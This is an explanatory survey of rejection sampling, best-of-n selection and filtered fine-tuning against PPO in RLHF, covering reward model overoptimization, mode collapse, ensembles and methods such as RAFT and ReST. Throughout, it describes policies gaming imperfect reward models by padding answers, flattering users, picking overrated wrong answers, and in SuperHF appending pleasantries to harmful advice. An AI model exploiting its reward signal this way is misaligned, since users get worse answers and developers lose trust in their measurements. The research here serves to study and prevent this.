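Anthropic used best-of-n mainly to collect better comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained a base model to behave as though a prompt of good example conversations came before every request, instead of training it on human demonstrations. Crowdworkers then chatted with the model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two responses. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one.

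Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran PPO against one while scoring the answers with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for PPO gave higher scores than the other. The researchers blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good responses.

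Best-of-n was one way to get more of them. Once the researchers had a reward model from the first batch of comparisons, they used it to select the responses that crowdworkers saw, usually from 16 samples each. The interface couldn't display a response until the program had generated and scored all the samples. After workers pointed out that this slowed them down, Anthropic raised their pay. Later, PPO models generated the responses. Over about five weeks, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy roughly weekly on the growing dataset, a process they called online training. The table shows how accurately the final reward model predicted workers' choices on each kind of data.

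| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n, usually $n=16$ | 52,000 | 70% |
| PPO models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model also scored the best-of-n responses higher than the starting model's responses, and the PPO responses highest. Bai and colleagues interpreted the falling accuracy as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart, and said it made them optimistic that online training would beat rejection sampling in the long run.

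The accuracy figures alone don't show this, because accuracy would also fall if workers were choosing almost at random between two equally good responses, and a reward model learns very little from such labels. The better argument is that best-of-16 always samples from the same starting model and can make a response at most sixteen times as likely, while each new PPO model can benefit from what the previous ones revealed. Filtering could have the same advantage if developers trained on the selected responses and then sampled again, but Bai and colleagues didn't try that.

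Anthropic tested whether the newer comparisons helped. It trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on the same number, split equally among starting-model, best-of-n and online comparisons. It then ran PPO against each with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. So the improvement came from better data and not just more of it, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the best-of-n comparisons from that of the online ones.

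Bai and colleagues compare the two methods directly only in an appendix. Crowdworkers rated responses from the starting model, each chosen from 1, 4, 16 or 64 samples, and more samples gave clearly better results. The online PPO models seemed to do about as well as best-of-64, or better. The researchers call this comparison rough because the best-of-n tests came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings.

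If the comparison is roughly right, PPO did as well with one sample as best-of-n did with 64, whereas in WebGPT best-of-64 did much better than reinforcement learning. Two of Nakano and colleagues' explanations may account for the difference. A chat assistant has no web pages to visit, so judging answers in hindsight helps less, and Anthropic's reward model had been trained on comparisons of PPO responses, while WebGPT's mostly had not.

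Reinforcement learning and rejection sampling may also be doing much the same thing early in training. Bai and colleagues noticed that PPO's reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Small changes to the model should produce this pattern, because a change of size $\delta$ alters the average reward in proportion to $\delta$ and the divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$. They saw a similar pattern in Stiennon and colleagues' results for rejection sampling. This also fits the theory, since the expected best of $n$ scores grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log n}$ when the scores follow a bell curve.

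Filtering did better when the aim was to avoid harm. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), also from Anthropic, compared three safety interventions by having people try to provoke harmful responses. The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to provoke, though the PPO models became harder to provoke as they grew larger. Avoiding harm is a somewhat easier goal than being helpful, because a refusal is usually enough. If a model refuses a harmful request only 10% of the time, 16 samples will include at least one refusal 81% of the time, which a reward model that favors harmlessness can then select.

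### text-davinci-002 and FeedME

In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API through which customers use its models, which the news site Axios also reported in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI described RLHF as the core technique, but said in a footnote that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method", to be described in a later publication.

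OpenAI described the method in late 2022 on a web page called "Model index for researchers", which has since been taken down but is archived. The page calls the method FeedME and defines it as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 among the FeedME models. On November 28, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it trained with PPO against a reward model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) gives InstructGPT's three stages as the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023, but for most of 2022 the leading InstructGPT models on OpenAI's API had no reinforcement learning stage of their own.

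FeedME is a form of filtered fine-tuning in which people do the filtering, so there are no reward model errors to exploit, but someone has to rate every sample. It keeps samples that reach a fixed rating rather than the best of each batch, so a hard prompt may contribute no examples. The samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the effects of reinforcement learning by imitating them.

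### The mode collapse correction

In late 2022, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI company Conjecture, published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", an essay about text-davinci-002. Mode collapse here means that a model strongly favors a few answers when many would do. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the reply about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

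Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, shortened the title to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, and added a correction. Janus had discussed the model's behavior with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the supposed cause. The essay's observations still stood, but they were now evidence that another training method can narrow a model's answers too. Much later, a reply to *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* argued that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied, but that its documentation was easy to misread and the company had done little to clear up the confusion. The reply seems right to me in substance, given the footnote, but few readers would have found that footnote.

 

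Filtering can narrow a model's answers quickly. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a question follow a cautious template, and that labelers give the top rating to 80% of those but to only 5% of the rest. The template then makes up 64% of the answers that pass. If the model learns to match that mix and developers filter its answers the same way again, the share rises to 97%. This could explain the reply about bugs, but not the number 97, which labelers had no obvious reason to prefer.

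The release of text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO, allowed a comparison. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 post also from Conjecture, repeated the random-number test and found that text-davinci-003 didn't collapse to 97. Across four prompts, the base model's choices weren't consistently more varied than those of the two trained models. The post suggests that PPO's KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks this penalty.

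That explanation is doubtful as a general rule. Bai and colleagues gave the KL penalty a weight of only 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary. They still found that PPO made responses less varied. A commenter on the Conjecture post also objected that next-token probabilities can miss sameness in longer texts. In the commenter's tests with Japanese waka verse, text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even switched to other forms. A later reference page, *mode collapse*, lists both RLHF and instruction tuning as causes. The evidence from these two models doesn't settle which method narrows answers more.

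Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, the PPO model, is also an imperfect test of which method gives better answers, because OpenAI may have changed the training data between them. Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI's human feedback, compared the two in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* by having them label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 was with them.

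The PPO model was also better at rhyme and meter, but its outputs were about 65% longer than text-davinci-002's. When Scale AI asked for one-sentence summaries, the PPO model averaged 42 words and text-davinci-002 averaged 23. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had favored longer summaries more than people did, and training with PPO against a similar score could have made the outputs longer here.

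## From 2022: what happens when the reward model is wrong

If a reward model slightly overrates long answers, using it to pick the better of two does little harm, but using it to pick the best of thousands starts to favor the overrated ones. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

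Tracking overoptimization is expensive when it requires many human judgments at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a second reward model in place of people.

### A "gold" reward model

Gao and colleagues treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer and called it the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then ran best-of-n and PPO against each proxy, mostly with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO experiments used no KL penalty.

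In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's reward set to zero, these formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $b$ is how fast that gain shrinks as the answers move away from the starting model's usual ones. PPO's gain per unit shrinks only with the logarithm of the distance, so its curve bends more slowly. The PPO formula can't be right at distances very close to zero, because its slope becomes infinite there.

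The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. That gives $d = a/2b$ and a gold reward of $a^2/4b$. At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is a gain of 1 at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 samples. The curve is quite flat around the peak, with a gain of 0.92 at 20 samples and 0.95 at 1,000. The gain returns to zero at about 24 million samples.

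The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a divergence of about 6. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10, and it predicted the gold reward well. This successful prediction is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, though it is one test in one setting. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's score.

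Larger proxies did better, and $b$ fell smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

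These are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. The table shows some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
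| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranked a tornado above the right answer. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so the scores this experiment treats as the truth are sometimes wrong too. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They measured how far a proxy departs from its labels, so any gap between those labels and what people want is additional error.

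### What the comparison with PPO shows

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also diverged further before it started doing damage. Best-of-n always samples from the starting model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step changes the model produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. For example, learning to write "large" instead of "big" increases divergence without making the answers better or worse.

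KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods, although it works well within each. PPO also moved farther from the starting model than best-of-n in the summarization and WebGPT projects, but that alone doesn't show that it exploited the reward model more.

Plotting gold reward against proxy score is a fairer comparison, because both methods optimize the proxy score. The two curves then look much more alike. At first PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. So the experiment gives no reason to think selection is safer than reinforcement learning at a given proxy score.

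A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't raise the gold reward, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The 2022 experiment didn't include filtered fine-tuning, but the arithmetic of best-of-n suggests how it would behave. A single round with 20 samples per prompt optimizes only mildly. But suppose the model learns to reproduce the selected answers exactly, and developers repeat the round with the same reward model. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile among the original model's answers, written as a fraction. After one round, the chance that an answer falls below $u$ is $u^{20}$. After two, it is $(u^{20})^{20} = u^{400}$, the same as for best-of-400. Four rounds are equivalent to best-of-160,000, a larger n than any in the experiment. Real training copies the selected answers only roughly,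 but repeated filtering against a fixed score can clearly optimize that score as far as PPO does.

### Selecting for noise

The simplest cause is random error. Suppose that the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score adds an independent error of the same size. Setting both averages to zero, an answer with score $s$ has an expected quality of

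$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The highest-scoring of 20 answers has an average score of 2.64 but an average quality of only 1.32. If the scores matched quality exactly, the selected answer would have an average quality of 1.87. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

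This kind of noise makes selection less effective, but it can't make additional selection harmful. With 1,000 samples, the average score rises to 4.58 and the average quality to 2.29. Gao and colleagues think that noise lowers $a$, the initial gain, and that something else causes the decline.

### Heavy-tailed errors

One possibility is that the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how heavy-tailed errors affect optimization.

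Suppose quality follows the same bell curve, but the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for $t$ of at least 1. An answer can score 10 or more if its quality and error are both at least 5, which has a probability of about 2 in a billion. It can also score that high if its quality is above average and its error is at least 10, which has a probability of 1 in 2,000. The second case is about 200,000 times as likely, so nearly every answer with such a score is ordinary. If the errors also followed a bell curve, the first case would be billions of times as likely as the second, and high scores would indicate high quality.

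Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for answers whose score passes a threshold, which is close to what filtering does. If the errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of the selected answers returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem, because with heavy-tailed rewards a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence by very rarely producing an extremely overrated answer.

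It isn't clear that real reward models have this fault. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found none worth using. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and produce a KL divergence of about 13.

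If errors are light-tailed, Gao's decline needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the score is right on average at every level of quality and errs only on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. These errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so they are light-tailed. Selection still fails because excellent answers are so rare that the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers the model overrated.

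### Length and flattery

Learned biases are the most familiar errors that depend on the answer. Among the answers that labelers compared, longer ones may usually have been better because they contained more information, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Selecting answers by that score then favors ones that are long for other reasons, such as padding, and eventually ones far longer than any that labelers saw. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimized policies produced very long answers where short ones would have been better. They attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers outside the range that the proxy was trained on.

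Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Gao's formula for PPO described this relationship accurately, although the quadratic in $d$ that Gao used for best-of-n had a similar error. Most of the models that were allowed to move far did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

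Length explained more of the learned preferences in the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters, than in the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop the decline, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

Flattery is harder to deal with, because the error can be in the labels. If labelers tend to prefer answers that praise their question or agree with their opinion, an accurate reward model will learn to prefer them too. Selecting the best of twenty answers then favors the most flattering one. More comparisons from the same labelers would only teach the preference more precisely, and an experiment like Gao's can't detect it, since it defines the gold model's judgments as correct.

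### Keeping n modest

The easiest remedy is to draw fewer samples, and the flat peak in Gao's curve suggests that this usually lowers quality only slightly. The right number depends on the reward model. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which people disagree. WebGPT, which used a much larger reward model, was still improving at 64 samples.

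In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline on questions with known answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated $n$ answers to each question, with $n$ up to 512, and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project chose among them. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy reached 79.3% at the best $n$ and fell to 71.5% at 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model was worse than useless on those tasks at large $n$ because it consistently chose wrong answers.

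Khalaf and colleagues argue that true quality has at most one peak as $n$ grows, so a program can find the best $n$ by searching for the point where the gain from further sampling is zero. This holds if quality rises and then falls once as the proxy score increases. If quality rises and falls several times, best-of-n can also have several peaks, although they state the theorem in general terms. The theorem also allows quality to keep improving as $n$ grows or to fall from the start. If it falls from the start, it is best not to select at all.

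The search requires true quality scores, from people or a stronger model, for a sample of answers. Filtering needs few of these scores because developers can generate one large pool of answers, have a few hundred judged, and estimate the result for every smaller $n$ from the same pool, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT.

Developers can also select less strictly from a large pool of answers. In one test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy reward ranked answers correctly except in the top 5%, where it reversed the order. From about 50 samples onward, well-tuned soft best-of-n gave 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer. For filtered fine-tuning, developers could get a similar effect by training on a random answer from the top quarter, as in Sriraman and Block's rule.

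### Several reward models

If reward models' errors are partly random, averaging several models should cancel some of the error. In the bell-curve example, the best of 20 answers had a quality of 1.32. Averaging five reward models with independent errors raises that to 1.70. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, quality rises only to 1.48, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.52.

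Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with open models and groups of five proxies. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values for the last layer and in the order of the examples. The researchers compared the average score with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other takes the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

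$$r_{\text{cautious}}(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(y),\dots,r_5(y)\big).$$

With correct labels, all three rules beat a single proxy by about 30% at 12,500 samples, and none showed a decline. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gain was up to about 75%, but the plain average showed a decline because one proxy with an extremely high score can pull the average up. The cautious rules still showed no decline. With PPO, eliminating overoptimization also required a small KL penalty.

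These gains are large for little extra compute, since the five models share one pre-trained base. Scoring takes five times as long, but filtering requires scoring each answer only once, and generating the answers usually takes more compute than scoring them. However, the proxies were small, with 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and the gold model was another reward model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) are less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They also found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the models in a group came from separate pre-training runs. But some forms of exploitation remained because every model in the group made the same mistake. Five models trained on the same labels will all have learned the labelers' preference for length or flattery, so comparing their scores won't reveal it.

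### Penalizing unusual answers

Regularized best-of-n lowers the score of answers that are unlike what the model usually writes. The obvious version subtracts a KL term, as PPO does, but *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that this mostly didn't improve on plain best-of-n. Its alternative raises the score of answers that resemble the others in the batch. This means comparing every pair of answers, so the computation grows with the square of $n$, which is practical for 20 samples but not for thousands.

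Yu and colleagues consider such penalties, including the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues, too blunt because they penalize good unusual answers along with bad ones. They instead measure how unfamiliar an answer is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The chat model generates these answers, and the training needs no labels. The network's prediction error is larger on unfamiliar answers, and the method subtracts this error from the answer's score.

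| Selection rule | Mathematics, best $n$ | Mathematics, $n=512$ | BigBench-Hard, best $n$ | BigBench-Hard, $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline in mathematics and also raised the peak. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked best without a reward model, even though the small network was trained only on grade-school mathematics problems.

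In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. A long answer with numbered steps halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom.

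Yu and colleagues point out that that answer also ignored the required format for the final number. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing answers in the usual format, which would help less with open-ended requests. Nobody has yet shown that the penalty works for those requests, where the best answer may well be unusual.

### Fresh comparisons

All these remedies leave the reward model as it is. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the answers it now selects and train it again. Gao's formula gives a rough idea of the benefit for PPO. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal parts, with a new reward model for each, and that distances add up and the coefficients stay the same. The total gold reward is then

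$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

The extra term grows with the distance but only slowly with the number of reward models. It also leaves $a$ unchanged, so new comparisons of the same quality don't reduce the loss from random noise. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested the general approach with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write short stories, with a copy of itself as the judge and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a scarce human expert. Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

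Training against the weak judge alone achieved 8% of that improvement before the expert's scores began to fall. Rewriting the judge's instructions with fresh feedback from the expert achieved up to 35%. Retraining the judge every few hundred steps on the expert's written critiques of the newest stories achieved about 80% with up to a twentieth of the expert judgments, and all of it with a third. A judge that learned only from the expert's numerical scores worked much less well. In a second test, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote research plans, retraining achieved the full improvement with a tenth of the judgments.

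Ye and Benton also found that overoptimization was hard to reverse, which is a reason to collect new judgments early. Filtering suits this because each round ends with a fixed model whose answers people can judge before the next round begins. Meta later collected preferences weekly while developing its chat models.

### Reading the selected answers

Rejection sampling also lets developers inspect the selected answers and remove the bad ones before the model learns from them. With PPO, the model has already learned from the first bad answers by the time anyone sees them. Comparing the average length of the selected and rejected answers takes a few lines of code and would reveal a strong length bias. Reading the highest-scored answer to each of a few hundred prompts would turn up bad answers that the reward model scores too highly, and probably a habit of praising the user.

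Reading answers works best for catching faults that are obvious on sight. The laundry answer looks careful and complete, so a reader would have to work through the problem to see that it is wrong. Labelers in a hurry may have approved answers like it in the first place.

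## From 2023: training on the selected answers, and tests against PPO

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, trained a model on the answers a reward model picked, which WebGPT and Anthropic had not done, and reported that it beat a model trained with PPO. A month later, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found PPO clearly better. Both groups started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so their results differ because of how they trained and judged it.

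### The algorithm

RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts.
2. Sample $N$ answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every answer with the reward model.
4. Keep the best answer to each prompt.
5. Train the model on those answers with ordinary SFT.

Each round samples from the updated model, so the candidate answers get better as training goes on. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round and up to 32 answers per prompt. With 32, they scored 65,536 answers per round to get 2,048 training examples. They stopped when the average reward leveled off, which took 15 to 18 rounds with 8 answers per prompt and 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32.

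The prompts often come from the SFT data. Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting, and says the method has no standard implementation.

RAFT can also include a KL penalty. Developers then rank the answers by

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

instead of by the plain score. This changes nothing in the first round, when the current model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$ are the same. In later rounds it favors answers that the starting model might also have given. With 8 answers per prompt, the strongest penalty that Dong and colleagues tried lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and kept the model closer to its starting point.

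### Which answers to keep

Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The best answer to each prompt is in bold.

| Prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | **0.6** |

RAFT would train on the five answers in bold. Another rule keeps the five highest-scoring answers in the whole table. It selects four of the same answers, but replaces the answer to prompt 5, which scored 0.6, with a second answer to prompt 3, which scored 0.7. The average score of the training set rises from 0.76 to 0.78, and the model gets no training on prompt 5.

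If low scores mean that a prompt is hard, the second rule drops the prompts where the model most needs to improve. Its one advantage is that it can skip a prompt when every answer is bad, whereas the first rule still trains on one of those answers.

The arbitrary zero point of each prompt's scores also distorts the second rule. If all the scores for prompt 5 were 0.3 higher, the top five would include two answers to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1. Subtracting each prompt's average score before ranking solves this, and the top five in the example are then the answers in bold.

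### RAFT against PPO

Dong and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons of chat answers to fine-tune LLaMA on the preferred answers and to train a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which predicted 75% of held-out comparisons correctly. They then ran both rejection sampling and PPO starting from the fine-tuned LLaMA.

| Model | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.77 | 145 |
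| PPO | 2.08 | 128 |
| RAFT, 32 answers per prompt | 2.29 | 156 |

On 100 prompts, human reviewers preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a second PPO model, trained with half the KL penalty, RAFT won 44 to 32, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison also favored RAFT because it updated every weight, while the researchers trained the PPO model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used LoRA because full PPO training ran out of memory. Dong and colleagues concede that PPO may be better when developers want only a slight change to the model, because the first rounds of SFT change it quite a lot. RAFT's balance between reward and fluency was better than PPO's only above a reward of about 1.85.

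### AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap way to test training methods. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 10,000 demonstrations and collected comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 prompts, once from crowdworkers and once from simulated labelers. The simulation used 13 language-model judges with different prompts and reversed a quarter of their choices to imitate human inconsistency. The researchers measured how often each trained model beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

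In the "people" column below, people labeled the training comparisons and judged the results. In the other column, language models did both. The margin of error is about 1.7 points throughout.

| Method | Win rate, people | Win rate, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT model, the starting point | 44.3% | 36.7% |
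| SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |

The filtered fine-tuning, which Dubois and colleagues call expert iteration, trains the model on best-of-n answers to new prompts. In the simulation, it kept 63% of the gain from best-of-1,024. With human annotators, it kept about a fifth, and its improvement over the starting model was within the margin of error. PPO gained almost 11 points with human annotators, more than best-of-n did.

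The last row is a simple version of the FeedME method behind text-davinci-002, in which a person chose the better of two answers. It made the model worse in the human test. FeedME selected more strictly, keeping only samples with the top rating, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI's method failed.

The ranking of methods also depends on how consistent the labels are. When the researchers replaced the 13 noisy judges with a single GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, and no method showed overoptimization. Neither result held with human labels. Someone who tests filtering with one consistent AI judge may therefore overestimate how well strong selection works with human labels.

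Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement between AlpacaFarm and RAFT. RAFT ran at least ten rounds of sampling and training, while AlpacaFarm's expert iteration ran only one. AlpacaFarm also seems to have had a better PPO baseline, since its PPO model clearly beat best-of-n, while RAFT's PPO model was limited to LoRA.

Length may account for some of the rest, since the winning method wrote the longer answers in both AlpacaFarm and the RAFT experiment. In AlpacaFarm, the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16 answers 570 and PPO answers 637, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated judges preferred longer answers. In the RAFT experiment, PPO shortened the answers and RAFT lengthened them.

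I find AlpacaFarm the better evidence on a single round of filtering, because it used far more test prompts and human labels throughout. It gives little reason to expect that one round will match a well-run PPO on open-ended requests.

### Repeated rounds: ReST and SuperHF

Sampling uses much of the computation in filtering, so it makes sense to reuse each pool of answers. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. A "Grow" step samples a large pool of answers from the model. Several "Improve" steps then train the model on the answers that score above a threshold, which rises each time. The model might learn first from the top half of the pool and then from the top tenth. Later Improve steps use better but fewer answers, and the pool contains none from the improved model until the next Grow step. ReST improved machine translation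 quality according to both automatic measures and human raters. Translation has a narrower range of good answers than chat, so the result may not carry over.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST to one selection and one training step per round, and gives a reason why repeating the rounds should help. Let $R(y)$ be a reward that is never negative, and let $q$ be any distribution over the answers with positive reward. Then

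$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{R(y)\,\pi(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

The selection step chooses $q$ in proportion to $R(y)\pi(y)$, which makes the two sides equal. The training step then changes $\pi$ to raise the right side, and the left side must rise at least as much. Alternating the steps therefore never lowers the average reward if both are exact. Real training uses a finite sample and a network that generalizes imperfectly, so the reward can fall. The guarantee also covers only the reward model's score, so it doesn't ensure better answers if the reward model is wrong.

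*SuperHF*, a Stanford course project by Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford, illustrates that danger. It trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 2,000 rounds, each time sampling many answers to one prompt and training on the best. The reward rose steadily, but the model learned to end its answers with pleasantries. When asked what to put in a friend's fridge to make it stink, it produced advice against harmful substances in the home, followed by "Have a great day too :) bye for now!" The reward model scored this answer 0.53, compared with 0.36 for a sensible refusal written by one of the students.

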